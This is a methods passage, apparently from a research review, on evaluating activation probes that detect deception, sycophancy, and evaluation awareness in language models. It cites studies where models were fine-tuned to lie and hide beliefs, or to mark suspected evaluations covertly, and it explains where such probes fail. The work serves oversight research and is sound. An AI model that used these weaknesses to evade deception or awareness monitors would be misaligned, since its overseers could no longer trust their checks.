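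The answer key is unreliable too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check the answers marked as correct in Llama 3.3 70B's samples. It disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of samples labelled honest and 34% of samples labelled as lies. A wrong key makes a correct answer look like a lie, which would explain why disagreements are more common among the lies. The checking model can also be wrong, but the team spot-checked the underlying questions by hand and found a similarly high error rate.

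### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. They surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so they trained their own models.

For each new model, the team wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as knowing that the user is a woman and denying it. The base model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and a second model lightly edited the answers. The team then fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers without the system prompt. They repeated this for seven behaviours in each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One of the 14 resulting models did not lie consistently enough, which left 13.

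To check beliefs, the team kept a response only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. For some behaviours, they also asked questions that depend on the belief without mentioning it. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, where the verb form shows the speaker's gender. Qwen 3.5 used the gender it had been taught in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. An earlier model from another team, trained to treat the user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

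Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. For a probe with the same training design as Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, median AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The AUC of a second probe, which reads activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

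The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the team gave the gender secret to an ordinary Qwen 3.5 as a system prompt, the first probe's AUC was still only 0.68, so it detects this style of lying poorly even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe reached at least 0.90 in the same test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

Verifying beliefs also limits the test to lies where researchers can detect what the model believes, which they did here mainly from its written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy of the four detectors, 0.82, partly because the team had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

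### A marker for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is similarly hard to label, because a model may not recognise a benchmark question as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its own answers. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the talk about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

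When its system prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, the trained model marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation brought the rate below 1% on every dataset tested. But the rate was only 6.3% and 0.4% on two sets of agent tasks, even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so a missing sign there is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing. The trained model also tended to mark prompts that the original model had said looked like test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not prompts where the original model had commented on an evaluator's intent (−0.09).

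Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes from the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, and used them to predict when the trained model would produce the sign. The best probe, read just before the reasoning began, had a median AUC of 0.661 over four datasets. Its AUC was 0.794 on WildChat and 0.850 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. The BBH result is weak evidence that the probe detects awareness, because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

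The median of 0.661 is probably a little too high, because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of eleven positions in the text. But fine-tuning may have changed the model's activations enough to make probes built on the original model less accurate. The study shows that these probes don't reliably predict the sign, but a probe fitted to the fine-tuned model might do better.

### Choosing the trait-absent examples

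The trait-absent examples, or negatives, determine which shortcuts can produce a high score. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a sycophantic reply agrees with a false claim and a candid reply states the truth. If every candid reply contradicted the user, a vector that detected only agreement would have an AUC of 1. They therefore included cases where the user is right and the assistant honestly agrees, which make up 29% of the negatives. A pure agreement detector now ties on 29% of pairs and ranks the other 71% correctly, so its AUC is

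0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855

That is still high enough to look like success, so an evaluator should also compute the AUC using only the genuine agreements as negatives, where an agreement detector would score 0.5. This check would not catch a vector for truthfulness, which could separate the replies perfectly because all the sycophantic ones are false and all the candid ones are true. To rule this out, the negatives would need to include false replies that don't express agreement, such as a factual error in answer to a neutral question.

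Good negative examples resemble the positive ones in everything except the trait. Cooney and colleagues asked their gender models whether they knew the user's gender and, for comparison, whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. The questions have the same form, but a model that denies knowing is lying about gender and being honest about age or hair colour.

A comparison can be useless if the negatives come from a different source from the positives. Yen had planned to compare claims that contradicted a biography with claims that only added details, but 157 of the 158 additions came from a separate version of the biographies with its own instruction. Any vector that detected the version would therefore have separated the classes. Yen relied more on a comparison within one version, between 108 claims that restored the original year and 62 that copied the altered one.

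### Keeping related examples together

Contrastive data contain near-copies by design, and a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Yen trained probes on NQ-Swap, which pairs each question with two passages, one containing the usual answer and one with a different name in its place. The two versions are almost identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that has closely fitted one tends to give the other the same, wrong label. With a random split, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split.

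Leakage between pairs can thus make a probe look worse than it is. Near-copies with the same label, such as repeated samples from one prompt, can make it look better than it is, because the probe can score well by memorising them. This effect is sometimes small. In Zolfaghari's data, keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split lowered the AUC by less than 0.007 in most models and by 0.019 at most.

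If the same instructions appear in both the training and test examples, the test cannot show whether the vector works with new ones. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors with 10 honest and 10 lying system prompts, then tested them with 64 different prompts of each kind and new questions. Test examples can also influence the probe through preprocessing, so Zolfaghari used only the training portion to calculate the means and standard deviations for standardising activations.

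Mistakes in preparing the text can change a result as much as a bad split. Input to many models should begin with a special token. The conversation template often inserts this token, and the tokenizer may then insert it again. Yen found this duplication in the pipeline for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where a probe had an AUC of 0.534, barely above chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the layer the procedure selected. Yen does not interpret the corrected AUC because the study included no comparison with random vectors for that model. Printing the tokens of one example before extracting activations usually catches this error.

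### Sample size and confidence intervals

An AUC from a small test set can be far from the value that more data would give. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for its standard error in 1982. If *A* is the AUC, *n*₁ the number of trait-present examples and *n*₀ the number of trait-absent ones, the standard error is

√{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₀ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }

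where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₀ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ approximates the probability that two random trait-present examples both score above the same trait-absent one. *Q*₀ approximates the probability that one trait-present example scores above two trait-absent ones. The formula needs these terms because two pairs that share an example are not independent.

For an AUC of 0.90, *Q*₁ is 0.818, *Q*₀ is 0.853 and *A*² is 0.81. With 20 examples per class, the sum in square brackets is 0.090 + 0.155 + 0.810 = 1.055. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. With 200 examples per class, the standard error is 0.016. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 0.80 to 1.00 with 20 examples per class and from 0.87 to 0.93 with 200.

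Adding examples to only one class soon stops reducing the standard error. With 20 trait-present and 2,000 trait-absent examples, it is still 0.046. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, each model generated 2,560 validation responses, but Qwen's validation set contained only two unsafe ones, both from the same family of scenarios. At an AUC of 0.90, two unsafe responses would give a standard error of about 0.15, regardless of the number of safe responses. Both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap give a standard error of zero when the AUC is exactly 1, so judging the precision of a perfect score on a small test set requires more data.

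The formula assumes the examples within each class are independent. Suppose 200 responses per class come from only 20 questions, with ten responses of each class per question. If all ten receive nearly the same score, the data contain about as much information as 20 responses per class, and the standard error is close to 0.05 instead of 0.016. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) uses about 173,000 decision points from about 16,000 conversations, so many of them share most of their text.

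The clustered bootstrap allows for this. The evaluator randomly draws as many questions as the original data contains, with replacement, takes every response to each drawn question, and computes the AUC. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Yen resampled people instead of questions, since several claims could come from one person's biography. The interval for one AUC was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without it. The two intervals are close because the 67 positives came from 63 people. With ten positives per person, the difference could have been large.

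### Choosing the layer without the test set

Choosing a layer on the test set can inflate its AUC by chance. For a useless vector, with a true AUC of 0.5 and 20 examples per class, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.092. If 30 layers gave independent results, the best would have an AUC of about 0.69 on average, or about 0.56 with 200 examples per class. The inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but it increases if researchers also choose the pooling method or token position on the test set.

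Grouping related examples does not prevent this. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* keeps all attempts at a problem in the same fold, but it states that it reports the maximum AUC over layers and uses the same scores to select the layer.

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice separate from the test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it to choose how strongly to penalise a probe's weights, and the same steps work for choosing a layer:

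1. Divide the data into five folds, keeping related examples together, and set one fold aside.
2. For each layer, train on three of the other four folds and compute the AUC on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has served as the test fold once, and average the results.
3. Take the layer with the highest average, retrain on all four folds, and score the fold set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the five folds set aside in turn.

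The procedure may choose different layers in different folds. The result estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, works on new examples of the same kind. The paper combines the scores from all five folds into one AUC. With difference-of-means vectors, scores from different layers may have different scales, so it is safer to compute an AUC for each fold and average them.

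The inflation was small in some studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 12 layers per model and found that the best layer's accuracy exceeded the accuracy under held-out selection by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC for Qwen2-7B of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 without it. This is weaker evidence because the 0.910 came from one fixed probe setting instead of the best of several.

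How the layer is chosen matters more when the test data differ in kind from the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook language and tested them on similar material in four styles, including textbook language. When the layer was chosen using textbook data alone, the average gap in AUC between styles was 0.160. Both rules that used test results from all four styles gave smaller gaps. Anyone who uses a vector on unfamiliar text will have to fix the layer before seeing that text, so the larger gap is the better guide to what to expect.

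## Comparing the score with random vectors and simpler detectors

An AUC of 0.5 is the right benchmark only for a score unrelated to the labels, and few directions in activation space produce one. Trait-present responses may also be longer, more formal or about different subjects, and almost any direction will correlate with some of these differences. An evaluator therefore needs to know what AUC a vector with no information about the trait would reach on the same examples.

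A standard significance test does not show whether a probe does better than random directions. Yen shuffled the labels of the test examples 2,000 times, and no shuffled set gave a best-layer AUC as high as the real labels did (p = 0.0005), so the probe's scores were related to the labels. But random directions reached AUCs of around 0.9 on the same examples, so many of them would have passed the test too.

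### Why an arbitrary direction separates two classes

Noël gives a short derivation. Let δ be the difference between the two class means, *d* the number of dimensions and *u* a random direction of length 1. Along *u*, the gap between the classes' mean scores is δ · *u*. The squares of *u*'s coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/*d* on average, while the product of two different coordinates averages zero. It follows that

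average of (δ · *u*)² = |δ|²/*d*

By the same reasoning, the variance of the scores within a class averages *V*/*d*, where *V* is the total variance of the activations, added up over all coordinates. Dividing one by the other removes *d*:

average d′² ≈ |δ|²/*V*

We call this ratio *R*. In the three-dimensional example from earlier, the squared distance between the means is 5 and the total variance is 6, so *R* is 0.83. A typical random direction then has a d′ of about 0.91, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.74, or 0.26 if the direction points the other way.

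Both signs are equally likely, because for every direction *u* its opposite could have been drawn instead, and the two AUCs add up to 1. The average AUC over all random directions is therefore exactly 0.5 on any dataset, however easy it is to separate. Only the spread around 0.5 is informative. If δ · *u* is roughly normal and the scores vary about equally along most directions, 95% of random directions have an AUC between

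Φ(−1.96√(*R*/2)) and Φ(1.96√(*R*/2))

Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the class means are 3 apart. The best vector has an AUC of 0.98, but *R* is only 9/4,096, or 0.002. As a result, 95% of random directions score between 0.47 and 0.53, and 0.5 is a fair benchmark. If the means were 64 apart, *R* would be 1 and the range would be 0.08 to 0.92. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so *R* can be large without such a large distance between the means. For instance, *R* is 1 if half of the total variance lies along a single direction and the means are 1.4 standard deviations apart along it.

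Noël found that *R* was two to three orders of magnitude larger than 1/*d* for test prompts and ordinary prompts. The formula predicted an average AUC of 0.570 for arbitrary directions at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. (These averages must treat an AUC below 0.5 as equally far above it, or they would be 0.5.) The formula is only a rough guide, since *R* varied by a factor of 8.2 between models while the observed AUC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. Noël suggests that the two classes may have different covariances, which the formula does not account for.

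### Four kinds of null

A null direction is a vector built to carry no information about the trait. The simplest kind is isotropic, meaning that all directions are equally likely. The evaluator draws each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, scales the result to length 1, and scores the same test examples with it. Beating this null shows that the trait vector separates the classes better than most directions do. This can be a weak test, because vectors extracted from real activations tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, and most random directions don't.

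Covariance-matched directions correct for this. One way to draw them is to subtract the average activation from every example, multiply each result by its own random normal number, and add up the products. The sum tends to point along the directions in which the activations vary most. The evaluator has to decide whether to match the covariance of the extraction data or of the test data, and the choice can change the conclusion.

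A third method is to shuffle the labels of the extraction data and extract the vector again. This keeps the texts, pooling and extraction method the same, and breaks only the link between activations and labels. For a difference of means, the result is similar to a covariance-matched direction, since both are random weighted sums of the same activations. For a trained probe, shuffling also shows how the probe behaves when the labels are unrelated to the activations. With contrastive pairs, the equivalent is to randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference before averaging.

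Sign flipping can fail to remove the trait. If every pair differed by the same vector, the flipped average would be a positive or negative multiple of that vector, so it would rank the test examples in the same order as the real vector or in reverse. In one published set of pairs that Noël measured, a single pair's difference has an average cosine similarity of only 0.138 with the full vector, so little of the shared part remains after the flips. In Noël's own prompts, which put identical tasks inside two fixed framings, the figure is 0.9925, so most sign-flipped vectors would be nearly parallel to the real one or its opposite. Flipping exactly half of the pairs avoids the problem because the shared part then cancels.

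The fourth kind comes from older work on probes by Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks in 2019. Researchers train the same probe on randomised labels and report the difference between its real and control performance as "selectivity". A probe that does almost as well on the control task may score well only because it can fit nearly any labelling. As Noël points out, this does not carry over unchanged to a difference of means that researchers extract from one dataset and score on another. They compute such a vector without the test labels, so it can't overfit them. Their main freedom is in how they construct the vector, so a null should go through the same construction.

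### A probe with an AUC of 0.98

Yen's results show how much the choice of null matters. Yen trained a logistic-regression probe on 852 NQ-Swap activations, from questions whose passage either agreed or conflicted with the usual answer. Yen then used the probe, without retraining, to score the claims that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written while splitting up the altered biographies. At layer 28, the last one, the probe had an AUC of 0.98 for separating the 108 claims that restored the original year from the 62 that copied the altered one. Its AUC was 0.94 for separating claims that contradicted the biography from claims that the biography supported.

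At the same layer, 95% of 1,000 isotropic directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the year claims. By the approximation above, this range implies an *R* of about 0.94, so the squared distance between the class means was almost as large as the total variance within the classes. The ranges had widths between 0.6 and 0.9 at every layer tested.

Many layers had AUCs far enough from 0.5 to look interesting, but the following three were all within the range of random directions. On the year claims, layer 19 had an AUC of 0.91 and layer 25 had 0.84. On the other comparison, layer 11 had an AUC of 0.18, which might suggest a strong signal with the wrong sign. The AUC at a given layer was also stable when Yen had the model write all the claims again five times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025. This stability is not evidence of a signal either, because any fixed direction, including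 a random one, has a stable AUC if the data stay similar.

Yen examined 21 layers, so some would exceed a 95% range by chance. To correct for this, Yen compared each layer with 2,000 new random directions and applied Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With isotropic directions, only layer 28 remained significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.02 for the year claims and 0.03 for the other comparison. Layer 18's p-value on the other comparison rose from 0.046 to 0.93 after correction. Directions with the covariance of the NQ-Swap activations gave the same result as isotropic ones. Directions with the covariance of the claims' activations spread out further, and no layer was significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.15 and 0.19 for layer 28.

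The number of null directions matters as well. Yen also trained 100 probes on shuffled labels. The smallest p-value that 100 draws can give is 1/101, and multiplying by 21 to correct for the 21 layers gives 0.21, so no layer could have been significant whatever its AUC. Reaching significance at the 5% level after this correction takes at least 420 draws.

Even layer 28 is hard to interpret. The software Yen used applies a final normalisation to the last layer's activations, so they are on a different scale from the others. Yen also did not test whether the probe was detecting the model's prediction of its next token. Before computing the nulls, Yen had decided to conclude that most layers carry a transferable signal only if the probe beat the nulls at half or more of the layers. It did so at far fewer.

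For comparison, Yen trained new probes directly on the claims. They had AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, even when the task was only to tell which version of the biographies a claim came from. The classes were so easy to separate that a high AUC was weak evidence of what a direction represented. The transferred probe did much worse than the new probes at almost every layer, so it missed information that was available.

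### How much of a published score a null can reproduce

Noël applied a similar check to scores that Manek published in 2026 for evaluation awareness in four Qwen2.5 models. Each score is the largest value of |AUC − 0.5| over all layers, so null directions must also be scored at their best layer and without regard to sign. Manek's vectors came from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. Noël flipped the sign of each pair at random, extracted the vector again, recorded the new maximum, and repeated this 200 times.

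The null directions' average scores were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The released code could present the prompts either as a system message or as part of the user's turn, and it did not record which had produced the published scores, so both were tested, giving eight comparisons. The average null score was higher than the published score in two of the eight, both for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the null averages were 0.220 and 0.203 and the published score was 0.190.

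For the smallest model, the conclusion depends on whether the presentation uses the system message or the user's turn. Its published score of 0.211 is about two standard deviations above the null average of 0.148 with one presentation, but barely above the average of 0.206 with the other. One model exceeded its null average by two standard deviations with the system message, two others did so with the user's turn, and none did so with both.

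These scores are too close to the null to count as evidence of evaluation awareness. This doesn't mean that at least 70% of each score comes from something else, because the null and the real vector may separate the prompts in different ways. A vector that does track evaluation awareness could still score no higher than a null on this test set. Noël also found the null hard to beat for refusal. Only three of the eleven combinations of a model with one of the two concepts exceeded their null by two standard deviations.

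The result can also depend on which null is used. With Noël's own prompts, the real score was below the isotropic null in six of seven models but below the shuffled-label null in only three. Real vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, so their AUCs are correlated. If a null's vectors are less similar across layers, taking the maximum AUC over layers gives it more independent chances at a high score. Noël's isotropic null reproduced the similarity between adjacent layers, but its vectors at distant layers were less similar to each other than the real ones were.

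Some results still hold after the comparison. In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation-awareness scores increase with model size, with a correlation of 0.600 across 15 models. Noël estimated how much of each score could arise by chance from selecting the best layer, typically 30%, and subtracted it. The correlation fell only to 0.561 because the amount subtracted barely depended on model size. Noël could not run the stricter test with null directions on these models.

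### Random directions that stayed near 0.5

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* appears to report the opposite result. Its vectors came from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the best layer separated 100 WildChat prompts from 100 prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUC above 0.7. Isotropic random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, and the paper concludes that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

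An average near 0.5 is guaranteed, so it does not support that conclusion. The useful evidence is the spread over ten repetitions. The paper describes this spread as tightly concentrated and plots it as shaded bands, but gives no numbers. With 100 prompts per class, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the bands can't be much narrower than that.

Some of the apparent disagreement with Noël comes from how the studies summarise their random directions. Suppose the AUCs of random directions average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Counting each AUC below 0.5 as equally far above it (0.45 as 0.55, for example) raises the average to 0.54. Also taking the best of 24 independent layers raises it to about 0.61. Only this last figure is comparable with a published best-layer score that ignores sign. Even 0.61 is well below 0.7, so if the spread was as narrow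 as the paper describes, choosing the best layer among random directions would not explain its result.

The test data probably account for the rest. The paper reads each prompt's final token after adding the model's conversation template, which normally ends every prompt with the same few tokens. Noël averages over all the tokens of prompts with very different formats. Yen reads the last token of each claim, which was a year in 39 of the 62 claims that copied the altered year but in only 22 of the 108 that restored the original one. Differences like these could increase the distance between the class means and so widen the range of random AUCs, although none of the studies tested this. (The layer-28 probe's AUC was 0.98 or higher both for claims that end in a year and for those that don't, so the final token does not explain that result.)

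The control with isotropic random directions rules out the possibility that almost any direction would separate MASK from WildChat, but a vector extracted from the same 16 pairs with half of the signs flipped would be a harder test. The paper also reports the rank correlation between each prompt's score and a judge's rating, from 0 to 3, of how much the model talked about being tested. The highest correlation at any layer for the paper's vector exceeded the highest for random directions in only two of the six models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124).

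### Classifiers that see only the text

Comparing a vector with null directions shows whether it is better than an arbitrary one, but not whether reading activations is worthwhile, because the text alone might be enough. Noël found that a classifier using only the words in each prompt could separate the 400 test prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real users' requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguished them. Unlike the activation vectors, this classifier was trained on labelled prompts of the same kind, so the comparison cannot show that it is the better detector. The result does show that a vector could score well by detecting the prompt's format.

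A fairer comparison trains both detectors on the same labelled examples. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines whether an assistant gives in when a user objects to being corrected. The user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user replies with a phrase such as "No, that's not true." The text-only classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each reply and gives more weight to words that few replies contain.

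| Model and type of sycophancy | Activation probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The small gaps are not surprising, given how differently the replies are worded. Replies that give in contain phrases such as "You're absolutely correct", while the others may begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." Baez and colleagues had also cut each reply to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given in, which removed most of the text that could have obscured the difference.

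When a word counter does almost as well as a probe, the data cannot show that the probe detects anything beyond wording. The probe still may not rely on wording, because one that tracked an internal tendency to please the user would score just as well on these replies. Baez and colleagues conclude that the activations, particularly Llama's, must contain at least a little information that is not in the text. The result doesn't quite establish this. TF-IDF ignores word order, so a better text classifier might close the gap. The probe also used the activation at the final token of the whole conversation, which can carry information about the user's messages, while the word counter used only the reply. Finally, with only about 100 examples in each test set, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03 for a single split. This is larger than the two gaps for Gemma, although averaging over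 five random splits reduces the error somewhat.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a much larger advantage for activations. They trained an attention probe on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. The training data were synthetic, and the six test sets included medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations about tool use. The probe's average AUC on the test sets was 0.916, and the best of several word-count classifiers did far worse.

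Two differences in design help explain why the studies disagree. Baez and colleagues tested on conversations made in the same way as the training data, so the telltale words were the same. McKenzie and colleagues tested on text from other sources, where words that signalled danger in the training data may be rare or used differently. They also used a word-count classifier to remove training examples whose label could be guessed from a few words, such as "minor" or "trivial" in low-stakes conversations. This filtering should improve the probe, but it also leaves a word-count classifier less to learn from.

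A probe that beats a word counter may still rely on individual words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification when they removed "emergency". The activations may also contain no information beyond what is in the text. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each conversation was high-stakes, its average AUC (given as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another) was higher than the probe's. GPT-4o had assigned the labels by reading the text, so a capable reader should be able to recover them.

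The strength of a prompted language model as a baseline depends on its prompt. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompt templates for each model and found that the choice could make a large difference, especially for small models. If a probe beats a language model that was tried with only one prompt, the model might still have matched or beaten the probe with a better prompt.

A text-only baseline is uninformative for some datasets. In AI Liar, only the system prompt differs between the two classes, so a classifier given only the answers must have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

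### Output confidence

An even simpler way to look for factual errors is to use the probability that a model assigns to each token it writes, since low probabilities may indicate that it is guessing. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions each. They compared how well correct answers could be distinguished from incorrect ones using a probe and using the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length.

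| Model | Probe | Output confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M parameters) | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Output confidence did better than the probe in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text reports six such models and a largest AUC gap of 0.157, but its results table supports only five and 0.101. With 500 questions, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 could be due to chance. The gaps for the two largest models are harder to attribute to chance. Roy and colleagues also reported the probe's best result over five token positions, which favoured the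 probe and makes its lower scores more convincing.

For these questions and models, the probe is not the most accurate way to detect errors. The activations may still contain the information needed to detect them more accurately, because the model computes its output probabilities from them, and a different probe might recover it. The result doesn't carry over to traits such as deception, since a model can assign high probability to the words of a lie.

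An evaluator comparing two detectors should put a confidence interval around the difference between their AUCs, by resampling the examples and computing both AUCs on each resample. Two detectors often do badly on the same examples, so the difference can be much more certain than either AUC.

### When a probe that ties is still useful

A probe may be worth using even if it is no more accurate than its competitor, most clearly because it needs less computation. According to McKenzie and colleagues, their attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model that reads the same conversation and 140 billion for a 70-billion-parameter one. This comparison assumes that the monitored model is already running, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation.

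Low compute use is a reason to choose the probe only over detectors that need more compute. A word counter also needs very little, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. If it matches the probe on text like that in deployment, as it nearly did for sycophancy in Gemma, compute use is a reason to choose the word counter. Output confidence also takes almost no compute.

A probe can also work better when combined with another detector that makes different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues ran their probe on every conversation, sent only those with scores near the median to a language model, and then averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when combined with the probe and run on 40% of the conversations as it did alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B also improved on the probe's results, even though that model alone was less accurate than the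 probe. But when they prompted Gemma-3-1B instead of fine-tuning it, the combination did much worse than the probe alone. Evaluators should measure the combined AUC before assuming a second detector helps.

The remaining reason to use a probe is that it can read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and so could stop a bad answer from appearing. Roy and colleagues consider this the main advantage of probes over output confidence. But the probe was less accurate at that point, with an AUC of 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B, while output confidence reached about 0.75 for both once the answer was complete. The fairest comparison for the early probe is with the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which the model computes from the activations at the same position. A classifier that reads only the user's question would also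 be available that early.

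## Testing whether the vector follows the trait or something correlated with it

A vector can outperform random directions and word counts while responding to something other than the trait. If every deceptive answer in a dataset follows a system prompt that asks for deception, the scores can't show whether the vector detects the deception or the prompt. An evaluator has to name the suspected confounder, build examples in which it and the trait occur separately, and recompute the AUC on them.

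### How to read the result

Two kinds of test can break the correlation between the trait and a confounder. In an unrelated test, the confounder is equally common in examples with and without the trait. In an opposed test, it occurs only in examples without the trait.

Suppose the trait adds *t* to a response's score, the confounder adds *c*, and the remaining variation is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ is *t* + *c* in the original data, where the two always occur together, and *t* − *c* in the opposed test. In the unrelated test, half of each class has the confounder, so the AUC averages over pairs in which both responses, one or neither has it. Every vector below has *t* + *c* = 2, so they all have the same AUC on the original data.

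| Effect of trait, *t* | Effect of confounder, *c* | Original data | Unrelated test | Opposed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

If the AUC doesn't drop, the vector doesn't rely on this confounder, though it may rely on another. In the unrelated test, an AUC of 0.5 means that the vector contains no information about the trait. In the opposed test, an AUC of 0.5 means that the effects of the trait and the confounder cancel out, and a lower AUC means that the confounder has the larger effect. Even then, the vector may contain some information about the trait, as in the third row.

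A test that reverses the correlation between the trait and the confounder can mislead in two ways. A vector that responds to the *absence* of the confounder will score well without detecting the trait, so the evaluator should also run a test with the correlation in its usual direction. The AUC can also fall because the new examples differ from the original ones in other ways. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a control set that differs just as much but keeps the original correlation.

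### Evaluation awareness and question format

As in Noël's data, the test prompts in studies of evaluation awareness are often multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts are users' requests, so a prompt's purpose is correlated with its layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two by collecting prompts for all four combinations of purpose and layout. The unusual combinations were test prompts that look like casual conversation, taken from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark, and users' requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

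The table shows the share of prompts that each of two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation. The standard probe was trained on only the two usual combinations, and the second probe on all four.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
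| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed layout almost perfectly, regardless of purpose. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova had sampled the users' requests to match the benchmark questions' distribution of lengths. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation after the language model had rewritten them in academic prose without changing their layout.

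A careless rewrite can hide such an effect. The rewriting model had filled in an answer in some of the first rewrites, and the standard probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94–95%.

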